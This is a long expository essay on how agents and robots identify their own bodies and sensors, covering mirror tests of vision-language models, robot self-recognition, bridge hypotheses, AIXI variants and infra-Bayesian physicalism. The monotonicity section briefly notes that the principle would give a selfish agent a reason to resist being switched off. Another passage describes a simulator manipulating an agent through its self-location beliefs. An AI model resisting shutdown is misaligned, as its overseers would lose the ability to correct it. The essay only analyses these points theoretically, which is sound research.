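On average, about 16 wrong dots remain after one step, 4 after two, 1 after three and 0.06 after five. If the wrong dots also move independently of one another, the probability that only the agent's own dot remains after k steps is (1 − 1/4ᵏ)⁶³, which is 37% after three steps and 94% after five. If they all move together, the averages stay the same, but either all 63 remain or none do.

The commands have to be random. A dot that always drifts left would match an agent that sent "left" every time. When the agent chooses at random, a wrong dot whose movement doesn't depend on the commands has a one in four chance of matching each command.

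Crossing off a dot after a single mismatch also works only if the agent's motors are perfect. If the agent's dot fails to follow one command in twenty, the agent will cross off its own dot within five steps about 23% of the time. Keeping a running score for each dot works better. The agent's own dot matches the command 95% of the time and a wrong one 25%, so each match multiplies the odds that a dot is the agent's by 3.8, and each mismatch divides them by 15.

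Neither method rules out a second dot wired to the same signal. The second dot matches whenever the first does, so the description fits both. Swapping them would leave the record of commands and movements unchanged, so no analysis of that record can distinguish them.

### People and programs in self-finding games

Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested 124 people on problems of this kind in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023). They start from the proposal that a self, in computational terms, is a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, together with the recognition of that representation as the agent. Lingens lacked that recognition in the library. To study it, they built several "self-finding" tasks from simple video games, in which players had to work out which of several candidates they were in order to play well.

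People performed nearly optimally. Well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which adjust a neural network to earn more reward, fell far short of optimal, although they excel at much more complex video games.

In many video games the player's character looks the same every time, so a program can learn what to do when that character is near a ladder without working out which figure it controls. If all the candidates look alike and any of them could be the controlled one, a single picture doesn't show which it is. The program has to keep track of the commands it sent, compare them with what happened next, and make some test moves before going after the reward.

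The study's machine results are now dated, since many newer agents use language models, which bring a great deal of general knowledge to a new game. Some tests of these agents don't require them to find themselves. The prompt in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) contains a grid with walls, a goal and the letter A, along with an explanation that A marks the agent's current position, like the red dot on a mall map.

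*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) describes a mirror test without the dot. Eight vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, each controlled a simulated body in a room of coloured cubes. Each model saw the room from the body's viewpoint and had to go to the cube that matched the body's colour, which it could see only in an unlabelled mirror. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in about 90% of runs and Ministral 3 14B in about 10%. When the instructions misstated the body's colour, Claude's success rate fell to 14%, although it had the mirror in view in every run.

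In the version closest to the dots, the room held one to six other bodies, some with similar or identical colours, and all of them could appear in the mirror. A model could be sure which reflection was its own only by moving and seeing which one moved with it. Success ranged from 19% for Gemma4 26B to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with standard errors of about ten percentage points. Gemma saw the mirror in 95% of its runs, so most of its failures came from how it used what it saw.

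These scores are an imperfect measure of whether a model can find its own body. A model that mistook another body's reflection for its own would still choose the right cube if the two bodies had the same colour. Claude scored 67% in the crowded room, but it scored 52% in a room with no mirror, where it could only have been guessing or using some shortcut. The leading companies have also released more capable models since, so the scores don't set a limit on what such systems can do.

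A model that can identify its own body may still fail to locate it. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), nine vision-language models steered a simulated body towards a target. In 5,473 runs the model had the target in view and reported seeing it, yet in 68% of those runs it failed to stop within 20 cm of the target. In 20% of the failures, the body had arrived but the model kept going. In another 30%, the model reported arriving too early. In 14%, the body was stuck against an obstacle while the model kept sending "forward". Comparing the command with the unchanged view would have revealed that the body was stuck.

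*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) suggests that a language-model agent could build a representation of itself in this way, by noticing which effects vary with its control signals. The paper's agent could already find the file that held its own prompt template.

### Nico in front of a mirror

Roboticists had built the comparison into their machines long before. Nico was a humanoid robot at Yale University with cameras for eyes and a jointed metal arm. Gold and Scassellati describe how it used timing to recognise itself in *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*. The robot first learned how long after a command it usually saw movement. It then treated whatever started to move within that window as its own. The same rule worked in front of a mirror, because the arm's reflection starts to move when the arm does. Scassellati called it "this dumb simple algorithm", according to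 *I, robot* in Yale Alumni Magazine.

The rule can fail when a person happens to move at the right moment. It also misses parts of the robot that don't move, though Gold and Scassellati discuss how to extend the rule to those parts. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) reports that the same group later gave the robot a statistical model of how its motor activity relates to the motion it sees, which let it combine evidence from several movements. After a few movements, the robot assigned a probability of nearly 1 to the arm in the mirror being its own, and a person moving at the same time was much less likely to mislead it.

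The robot in *Robot self/other distinction* (2020) also ignored appearance. It learned to predict how its view would change when it moved, and where its hand would appear in a mirror. It recognised itself by accumulating evidence that its own actions had produced what it saw.

This success shows that the method works, but the robots didn't discover it. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) reviews earlier systems and concludes that self-recognition was "largely engineered" in most of them. The designers had decided in advance that matching movement would count as "me".

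That decision isn't always right. When Nico waves, its arm, reflection and shadow all move on command. If it pushes a box, the box moves too. The description then fits several things, most of which aren't parts of the robot. Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng, in *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies*, dealt with part of this problem by combining sight with touch and a humanoid robot's sense of its own joints. The robot could then tell sources inside its body from sources outside it while it handled objects.

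### Bennett's orders of self

In these systems, the robot's record of its own commands is simply available. Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, bases an agent's lowest-order self on the difference between what the agent does and what it merely observes. He aims more broadly to show that a system without several orders of self lacks ingredients of human-like consciousness, but his definitions and proofs concern behaviour.

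Bennett represents each episode in an agent's history as a set of statements that were true in it. Some episodes are the agent's own interventions and the rest are observations. A set of statements c is a candidate for the agent's "causal identity" if

c ⊆ I for every intervention I, and c ⊄ O for every observation O

So the statements in c are all true whenever the agent acts, but never all true when it only watches. The agent's first-order self is the weakest candidate, the one that can be extended into a fuller description in the most ways.

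A robot with four episodes in memory illustrates the definition:

| Episode | Kind | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | intervention | command sent, arm moves, lamp on |
| 2 | intervention | command sent, arm moves |
| 3 | observation (a technician pushes the arm) | arm moves, lamp on |
| 4 | observation | lamp on |

Both interventions include "command sent" and "arm moves". "Arm moves" alone isn't a candidate, because it is also true in episode 3. "Command sent" and "command sent and arm moves" are both candidates. "Command sent" is the weaker of the two, so it is the robot's first-order self.

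Bennett proves that no part of the first-order self would do the same job. The first-order self is defined as the weakest candidate, and removing a statement always leaves more ways to fill in the rest, so any smaller candidate would have been weaker and chosen instead. The theorem assumes that there is at least one candidate. If the robot had no term for "command sent", the two interventions would have only "arm moves" in common, and there would be no candidate.

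In another theorem, Bennett proves that if an agent would benefit from treating its own actions differently from events it merely sees, even when their contents look the same to it, then its internal state must mark the difference. If an action and a seen event left the agent in the same state, it would respond to both in the same way and lose the benefit. The proof shows that the agent needs a mark, but not how it gets one. The definition of the first-order self doesn't explain this either, because it starts from episodes already divided into actions and seen events.

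Bennett's first simulation tests how an agent should choose among several ways of separating the kinds. Each simulated world had 32 to 64 possible states and a vocabulary of 9 to 13 terms. In the training data, a misleading sign always accompanied the pair of terms that Bennett designated as the true self, as if the lamp had lit up every time the robot acted. One selection rule chose the weakest description that fitted the data, and another chose the shortest. The two rules chose different descriptions on about 31% of the tasks.

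When every unseen circumstance was equally likely, the shortest description did worse than the weakest by 13 bits on average, which made its odds of still being correct in new circumstances about 8,000 times lower. The weakest description lost nothing, but Bennett had already proved that it is the best choice under that assumption. In a more informative trial, circumstances had different probabilities, and the average loss was 0.2 bits for the weakest description and 7.3 bits for the shortest. These results are evidence about how to generalise from labelled examples, but no agent in the simulation sends commands or finds a body.

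In his scheme, a second-order self is the agent's representation of how an audience represents it, and a third-order self repeats that step. In the second simulation, a speaker had to get a message to a listener whose way of decoding messages had changed. Speakers who first sent two well-chosen test messages succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 19% for those who sent none. In the third simulation, another party never trusted an agent that kept silent or made promises it could break without penalty. When the agent could pay to remove its option to cheat, it won trust in 44% of the shortest games and 95% of games five times as long.

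Bennett holds that the successful speakers need a second-order self and that the agents who bind themselves need a third-order one. Whether they do depends on how broadly we read the definitions. A program could handle a listener who may reverse every message by following one instruction, which is to reverse the real message if the test message comes back reversed. Few people would call that instruction a representation of how the listener sees the speaker.

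### Where "I send" comes from

The agent with 64 dots started with a record of its commands, but nothing so far explains why it takes those commands to be its own. Suppose the storeroom's radio keeps a log with one column of commands for each robot. Anyone who compares the log with the camera's picture can work out which column's commands move which entry. But the robots share the log, as they share the camera's file, so each robot would still have to know which column contains its own commands. It could decide to send "left" and see which column changes, but then it would need to know which decision is its own.

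An ordinary robot escapes this regress because its program stores only the commands it has just sent. *The Philosopher and the Beetle* (Wotton, 2024) sets out an account from Perry's later work that explains why this is enough. Some ways of gaining information normally tell an agent only about itself. Seeing a mug, for example, normally carries the information that the viewer is seeing a mug. Perry uses the term "self-notion" for the part of an agent's mind that collects such information and uses it to guide actions, such as eating, that normally affect the agent itself. The agent doesn't have to check whom the information is about, because the way it is built normally guarantees that the information is about itself.

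A robot's record of its own commands can belong to a self-notion in this sense, as long as nobody swaps the cables. Once the robot finds that entry 2 moves on command, it can connect that entry to its self-notion, much as the shopper connected what he knew about the torn sack with what he knew about himself. The robot can then use the battery level in entry 2 to decide when to go to the charger.

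But an agent can control a body without being that body. Someone with a remote control could use the same method to find her toy boat among 64 boats on a pond, without concluding that she was the boat. The ceiling-mounted agent likewise moved its hands without being identical to them. The battery in entry 2 matters to the storeroom robot only because it also powers the robot's controller, and matching movements don't show that it does.

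### Delay, shared control and copies

Delay is the easiest complication to handle. Suppose the agent's dot responds to each command after a fixed delay of zero to nine steps, and the agent doesn't know the delay. It has to test 640 combinations of a dot and a delay. A wrong combination matches one time in four, so the expected number of wrong combinations left after k comparisons is 639/4ᵏ. That is 0.6 after five comparisons and 0.04 after seven. An agent that doesn't know the delay therefore needs about two more comparisons than one that does, and it also has to wait for the dot to respond.

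A person who imitates a robot usually lags behind it, so delay can even help to tell the two apart. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* points out that two robots of the same make will have very similar delays, so timing won't distinguish them.

When agents share control of a dot, it can fit each agent's description of its body to a degree. Suppose a dot obeys one agent on a random half of the steps and a second agent on the rest. It follows the first agent's command half the time and matches by chance in a quarter of the remaining steps, so it matches five times in eight. An agent that crosses off dots after one mismatch will keep this one for five steps only about 10% of the time. An agent that counts matches over 40 steps can expect about 25 from this dot and 10 from any other. But the second agent will find the same dot, so each will have correctly found a body whose control it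 shares with the other.

Copies of an agent make its own body harder to find when they choose the same actions. *BrainCog* (2022), a paper on a software platform for brain-inspired AI, describes three identical robots that moved their arms at random in front of one mirror. Each robot had learned how the angle of its arm related to the angle it saw. It predicted how its next movement would look, compared the prediction with the three reflections and chose the closest. The robots looked the same and used the same method, but each could pick out its own reflection because their movements differed.

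Now suppose the three robots take their "random" movements from the same stored list and start together. Each sees three reflected arms that match its commands. Only one arm moves *because* of those commands, so if "when I send" means "because I send", the description still fits one arm. A robot can't find that arm by stopping for a moment, because the others run the same program and stop at the same moment. To find their own arms, the robots must differ in some way, such as having noise in their sensors that changes what each one does next.

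A twin wired to the same signal is a harder case, because the agent's commands move both bodies. If the agent commands a stop, both stop, and noise in the program reaches both motors equally. As far as output goes, the agent has two bodies, but its input may still single one out. If one twin hits a crate while the other rolls on, the agent can check whether the picture from its own camera has stopped moving.

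## An agent that must find its own sensors in a model of physics

The robot whose commands moved two bodies could still check the picture from its own camera. A cable carried that picture straight to its program, so the robot didn't have to find the camera. But suppose the robot's world model describes the storeroom atom by atom, as a physicist would, with nothing labeled "camera". Before the robot can compare the model with what it sees, it has to know which atoms form its sensors and how their states correspond to the numbers that reach its program.

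### Why an ideal predictor has no entry for itself

The best-known mathematical ideal of prediction avoids this problem. Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, considers every program that could have produced the data so far. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. Programs whose output conflicts with the data drop out, and the weights of the rest determine the prediction. If only two programs are left, a 10-bit one that prints 0 next and a 12-bit one that prints 1, their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the probability of 0 is 80%. In general, the total weight behind the data x is

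M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

and the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x).

AIXI extends this method to an agent that acts. Each of its hypotheses is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints the agent's inputs, which include a reward. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its rule for choosing actions.

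AIXI has no entry for itself because the programs it uses as hypotheses don't need one. A program may simulate a whole storeroom to produce its next output, but AIXI compares only that output with the input it receives, so it never has to work out which physical object receives the input. It also couldn't find an exact copy of itself among its hypotheses, because it is harder to compute than any of the environments they describe.

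### Tiles that predict no colours

The same problem arises for an agent whose hypotheses are about physical objects. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013), a forum post based on ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai receives colours in groups of four, such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. It believes it lives in a grid of nine tiles, each white, black or grey, and that it is the black tile in the middle. Only the four tiles that share an edge with it can affect it.

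Cai can't predict the colours it will see from a complete account of the tiles alone. Even if it knows that the tile to its north will turn grey, it can't tell whether to expect magenta. To do that, it also has to assume that its colours come from the tiles around it, that they arrive in a certain order, and that it sees grey tiles as magenta. Bensinger calls such an assumption a bridge hypothesis, because it links events in a model of the physical world to the agent's own inputs.

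He gives two hypotheses that fit every colour Cai has seen so far:

| Hypothesis | Bridge from tiles to colours | How the tiles change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. There are further rules, with exceptions, for tiles caught between two others. |
| B | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Nothing else changes. |

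Hypothesis A has a simple bridge and complicated physics, while B has simple physics and a more complicated bridge. They predict different later colours, so Cai can't treat the bridge as a detail to settle afterwards.

Cai also has to count the complexity of both parts. If it ignored the complexity of bridges, it could suppose that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If it accepted only the simplest bridges, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

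Bensinger objects to writing the correct bridge into the program as a fixed axiom, because designers aren't certain how an agent's data arise from its hardware, and the hardware may change. If the storeroom robot had a fixed bridge and a technician moved its camera, the robot would misread everything it saw and couldn't consider the right explanation.

### The reply that the bridge builds itself

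Several readers of the post doubted that an agent needs a separate bridge. One pointed out that Cai could write each hypothesis as a single Python program whose only output is the next colour. The bridge could be a separate function or be spread throughout the code, and the predictions would be the same.

Another reader described how AIXI would do this. Let S(t) be the state of the physical world at time t. AIXI would favour a program that computes S(t) and then applies a function f, which finds the machine that runs AIXI and reads off its inputs. The predicted input is f(S(t)), and f is the bridge. A short program that simulates the world and predicts the inputs well must contain something like f, so nobody has to build it in.

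This reply is right about prediction, but AIXI uses f only to predict its next input, so it doesn't learn from f that a certain machine is itself. The same reader worked out what might happen if AIXI considered an action that would destroy the machine. Suppose f reads the electric field at certain points, where the machine's memory happens to be. There will still be an electric field at those points after the machine is destroyed, so AIXI may predict further inputs and rewards that nothing will receive.

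A third reader suggested that AIXI could find out by experiment. If it changed one bit in a nearby laptop and its visual input turned blue, it would have evidence that the laptop mattered to it. Bensinger answered that AIXI can represent only programs that print digits, so it can't represent "X is myself". He added that it can't represent its own destruction either, since Solomonoff induction predicts an endless series. That last claim is slightly too strong, because the version that Wyeth and Hutter use leaves some probability for an interaction that stops, though an agent that expects this is still only predicting its inputs.

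### What pointing costs

An agent could match its experience to almost anything if its bridge were long enough. One of Bensinger's readers imagines an agent that thinks it is a rock, using a long list that matches the rock's atoms to the agent's past experiences. The list fits the past but fails at the next input, so the agent has to keep adding to it. The length of a bridge is therefore a natural measure of how far-fetched it is.

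Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, measures bridges this way. His most extreme example is the string made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. A very short program prints the whole string, which contains every finite string of 0s and 1s, including a description of our universe if a finite one exists. But we can't use the string to predict anything until we specify where in it we are, and that takes about as many bits as the description itself.

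Hutter therefore scores a theory by the combined length of two programs. A program q generates the world, and a program s extracts one observer's data from that world. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's past data exactly, he chooses the one with the smallest value of

Length(q) + Length(s)

Hutter estimates how many bits it takes to pick out one person in a known universe. If about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, specifying the Sun takes about 75 bits. Specifying the Earth among eight planets takes another 3, and one person among seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, far fewer than the theory of physics itself needs. Hutter guesses that a program for known physics would fill ten pages, or about 160,000 bits, though the shortest one might need only a tenth of that.

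But a person's number on a list doesn't specify how to read the signals in her optic nerve. Hutter's program s has to specify that too, and the 111 bits don't include it. Some researchers think the whole bridge probably takes more bits than the laws of physics.

Suppose a plain theory of the storeroom takes 1,000 bits, and the robot needs a 20-bit pointer to locate its sensors in that theory. A rival theory adds a beacon above the robot, which makes the theory 10 bits longer but the pointer shorter. Both theories fit the robot's data.

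| Theory | World program | Pointer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storeroom | 1,000 bits | 20 bits | 1,020 bits |
| Storeroom with a beacon | 1,010 bits | 5 bits | 1,015 bits |

If only the world program counted, the plain theory would get 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the beacon theory. With the pointer included, the beacon theory is 5 bits shorter in total, so it gets 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the plain theory. If these are the only two theories left, the beacon theory has a probability of about 97%.

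Hutter derives such weights by counting programs. Suppose all programs of 1,100 bits are equally likely to have generated the data, and the computer ignores anything after the end of a working program. The plain theory leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ of these programs begin with it. The beacon theory leaves 85 bits free, so 2⁸⁵ programs begin with it, 32 times as many. The argument assumes that chance picked both our world's program and our place in that world, which nobody can check.

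New data can overturn the result. If the plain theory predicts the next five binary digits with certainty and the beacon theory gives each a probability of one half, the two theories' weights become equal once the predicted digits arrive.

Hutter treats the dispute about the solar system the same way. A model with the Earth at its centre describes what astronomers see fairly directly, so the observer program is simple. A model with the Sun at its centre needs an extra calculation to turn the planets' positions into what someone on a moving Earth would see. If both models fit the data, the Sun-centred one is better only if its world program is shorter by more than the length this calculation adds to the observer program.

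An agent can't use data to choose between pointers to exact duplicates. Suppose a theory contains two identical robots in identical surroundings, and that a 5-bit pointer leads to one and an 8-bit pointer to the other. Both pointers produce the same inputs, so every new input supports both equally, and the ratio of their weights stays at 8 to 1 however long the robots run. That ratio depends on the programming language, and another language might reverse it. Each robot can still predict its inputs until their surroundings begin to differ, and it can then tell from the first input that differs which pointer is right.

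Duplicates can also make up for the weight lost by needing a pointer, because Solomonoff induction adds up the weights of all the programs that fit. If a world contains 1,024 duplicates and each needs a 10-bit pointer, together they weigh as much as a single robot that needs no pointer. Hutter's rule would still add 10 bits, because it counts only the shortest pair.

### Problems with paying for a pointer

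A total of 1,015 bits may matter little to Solomonoff induction, which makes only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes before it predicts as well as a kilobyte-long program. Practical learners may do much worse. An agent that gets a reward only for entering the right n-digit password may have to try 10ⁿ passwords, so each extra digit makes the task ten times longer.

Describing hypotheses in terms of inputs can also make implausible ones simple. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, the ordinary laws of physics hold until every pixel of the robot's camera goes black, and then everything changes. In terms of inputs, "every pixel is black" takes only a few bits to state, so this hypothesis gets substantial weight, and the robot would be seriously unsure what would happen if someone threw a towel over its camera. In terms of atoms, the same exception would require a long description of the camera,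 so the robot could almost ignore it.

A powerful agent in some other possible universe could exploit the way hypotheses lose weight when the robot's inputs are hard to point to. Suppose it simulates the storeroom and makes those inputs very easy to point to. Like the theory with the beacon, the hypothesis that the robot is in this simulation could get more weight than the true one. If the robot came to believe it, the simulator could influence what the robot does by choosing what happens next in the simulation.

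### Which computations the universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a framework for agents that don't need a pointer. Such an agent works out which computations the universe runs, and which inputs the universe runs the agent's own program on.

The framework builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every possibility a probability, while an infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions. It judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. It can therefore leave a question entirely open, such as what its own program will output.

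A toy universe with one robot, a charger and a shelf shows the steps. The agent is a program, G, that knows its own source code, perhaps by the same trick as a quine. Given the input "battery low", G outputs either "drive" or "stay". A "computational universe" is a complete list of what every program outputs. Only two such lists are possible here, because G is the only program and it has two possible outputs. The toy universe also has two physical states, since the robot ends up either at the charger or at the shelf.

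A hypothesis is a joint belief about the lists and the physical states. If the motors follow G, "drive" can occur only with the charger and "stay" only with the shelf. The agent does not assume which answer G gives.

The next step is the bridge transform. It turns the hypothesis into a belief about triples (y, α, x), in which y is the actual list, x is the physical state, and α is a set of lists that includes y. The set contains the lists that the physical world leaves open. In the simplest case, where a hypothesis only divides combinations into possible and impossible ones, the rule for a triple is

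(y′, x) must be possible for every y′ in α

Suppose G answers "drive" and the robot is at the charger. α could contain both answers only if G could answer "stay" while the robot is at the charger. It can't, so α contains only "drive". Someone who knew the robot's position could work out G's answer, and in this sense the universe runs G.

Now suppose a bolt holds the robot at the shelf. Both answers are compatible with what happens, so α can contain both, and the universe may not run G at all. Wheels that sometimes slip give a result in between:

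| Hypothesis | If G answers "drive" | If G answers "stay" | Whether the universe runs G |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motors obey G | charger | shelf | certainly |
| A bolt holds the robot | shelf | shelf | possibly not |
| The wheels slip | charger 90%, shelf 10% | charger 20%, shelf 80% | with a probability of at least 70% |

The 70% is the difference between the 90% and 20% chances of reaching the charger. The remaining 30% is the overlap between the two distributions, and it would be the same whatever G answered.

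Adding a second input, "battery full", gives four lists, one for each pair of answers. Suppose the robot's position depends on G's answer to "battery low" but nothing depends on its answer to "battery full". The transform then shows that the universe runs G on "battery low", but not whether it ever runs G on "battery full". So the agent learns which input it gets in this universe, although the hypothesis doesn't mention a sensor.

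To compare plans, the agent supposes that G follows each one in turn. It does this only for histories that the universe actually produced by running G at every earlier stage too. A copy that somebody starts with false memories therefore doesn't count.

Ordinary probabilities wouldn't work here. If the agent were certain that G outputs "drive", only one list would remain, and every universe would count as running G. Similarly, we can't usefully ask whether the universe runs the sum 2 + 2, because we already know the answer. The transform therefore gives a definite answer to MacAskill's question of which function a machine computes, but that answer depends on what the agent already believes about computations.

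### An agent that doesn't assume it exists

AIXI can't consider that it might not exist, since each of its hypotheses is about inputs to AIXI. By contrast, the hypothesis about the bolted robot describes a storeroom in which G may never run. Other hypotheses may include one copy of the agent or a thousand.

If the universe doesn't run G, all plans have the same result, so hypotheses about such a universe hardly affect which plan the agent chooses. The same is true of a universe so large that it runs G on every possible input, because everything happens there whatever the agent decides. The agent is therefore guided mostly by hypotheses in which it exists and its choice matters. A theory that explains why somebody built the robot gains influence relative to one in which the robot is a freak accident. People reason similarly when they treat the fact that evolution explains their existence as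 evidence for evolution.

Such an agent can identify the computation it runs and its input without identifying the machine that runs it. If two robots both receive "battery low" and both obey G, the transform gives a single result, that the universe runs G on "battery low", which doesn't pick out either robot. To decide which machine to protect, the agent would need a goal that refers to one machine in some other way.

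### Why more can never be worse

The transform can establish that the universe runs a given program, but it can never rule one out. A closer look at the storeroom might reveal a small light on the bolted robot that shows G's answer, in which case the universe runs G after all. The main objection to the framework follows from this limit. The agent plans for the worst case, so it has to assume that the universe runs any additional computation that would be bad.

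Suppose the agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. Its designer wants it to like the red room and hate the green one, so gives it the losses in the middle column, where lower is better. The agent will act on the losses in the right-hand column, each of which is the highest loss among all the universes that run at least as much.

| What the universe runs | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
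|---|---|---|
| neither room | 5 | 10 |
| the red room only | 0 | 6 |
| the green room only | 10 | 10 |
| both rooms | 6 | 6 |

The agent no longer dislikes the green room. It scores the red room alone the same as both rooms, and the green room alone the same as neither. Whatever losses its designer chooses, the agent will act as if running more computations could never make things worse. The framework's creators call this the monotonicity principle.

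Under this principle, an agent that cares only about its own experiences must rank death as the worst possible outcome and can never consider another copy of itself harmful. An agent that cares about the world in general must rank the destruction of everything as the worst outcome. Many people can imagine worlds worse than nothing, so the principle fits human values badly. It would also give a selfish agent a reason to resist being switched off.

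The designers considered several responses. One is that people may not be perfect physicalists, since nothing in their evolution required it. Another is that perhaps an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so people who seem to prefer death to some fates are really giving weight to an afterlife. A third is to accept the principle. The designers argued that the damage might be small in practice, because a choice between destruction and something worse would arise only after much had already gone wrong.

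A non-monotonic version is possible if the agent assumes that the universe runs only what its physics requires. The middle column would then keep its intended losses. But this agent would conclude that the universe with the bolted robot doesn't run G, and would have to retract that when it noticed the light. A more detailed description of the same world could contradict a coarser one, and the designers expect this to interfere with learning. They have since indicated that there seem to be other ways around the principle, so the objection may not apply to every version of the framework.

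### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses have to predict its actions as well as its inputs, as if a single process had produced both. They regard infra-Bayesian physicalism as a more extreme departure from AIXI than joint AIXI is.

Joint AIXI treats its own choices as evidence. Suppose two programs have equal weight, and the first assigns a 90% probability to the robot driving while the second assigns 30%. If the robot drives, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the first program before any new input arrives. This makes joint AIXI similar to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

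Wyeth and Hutter prove that such an agent, joint AIXI, can fail in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its input repeats the choice. AIXI learns this pattern. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next input will match its action, and the probability it gives to the whole series of inputs falls towards zero.

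This method loses some probability at each step because some programs stop printing. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum corrects this. For example, if a 0 has a probability of 0.3 and a 1 has 0.6, dividing each by 0.9 makes them add up to 1. With this correction, joint AIXI's predictions become accurate in the long run in every deterministic environment that the theory covers, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is still open.

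It is also unclear how much the failure matters. The proof uses actions chosen to cause the failure, and joint AIXI might never choose them. Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than its own hypotheses, so none of them correctly describes how it chooses actions. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case for this reason.

Joint AIXI predicts one long sequence in which actions and inputs alternate, so it always knows which items are its own actions. It doesn't find itself in a model of physics. If one of its programs simulated the storeroom, that program would need a bridge from the robot's sensors to the inputs and another from the robot's motors to the actions. Both bridges would be somewhere in the code, like the function f, and joint AIXI would never have to notice them.

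Wyeth and Hutter view more favorably a version of AIXI that researchers at MIRI built with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the device. The oracle lets an agent consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, but the agent would still need unlimited computing time.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a theory of agents that predict themselves. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a "universe", which includes both the agent's way of choosing actions and its environment. The agent starts out uncertain about both, and it learns about itself by predicting its actions and seeing which ones it takes.

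The agent's predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when several agents model one another, because each agent's hypotheses must include the other agents and their hypotheses about it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their idealised agents meet the condition while considering every computable universe.

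The theory also explains why such an agent would expect similar agents to act as it does. Suppose a robot's program takes 500 bits. Describing a universe with two robots that run different programs of this length takes 1,000 bits for the programs. If both run the same program, the description needs only the 500 bits and an instruction of perhaps 10 bits to use the program again. Universes with shorter descriptions get more weight, so the agent begins with a bias towards worlds in which other agents resemble it. Its own actions are then evidence about what they will do.

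In the prisoner's dilemma between twins in separate rooms, an agent of this kind expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating, but it requires the agent to pick out "this very function" and imagine it giving a different output. Meulemans and colleagues' agent needs only a correlation between its own actions and its twin's. They define a state in which every agent responds as well as it can to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others, and prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to that state.

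They suggest that these agents are a useful model of current AI agents built on large pretrained networks, which also predict actions and inputs together. The comparison is loose because the proofs concern agents with unlimited computing time and a starting belief that covers every computable universe.

Their agent is part of the world it models, but it doesn't have to search for itself because every universe it considers already comes divided into the agent's actions and the inputs it receives. Unlike AIXI, it can model changes to the way it chooses. If a technician plans to rewrite the storeroom robot's program tonight, this agent can predict that it will choose differently tomorrow, whereas AIXI can't represent that change. But the agent can make this prediction without knowing which of the computers on the shelf the technician will open.
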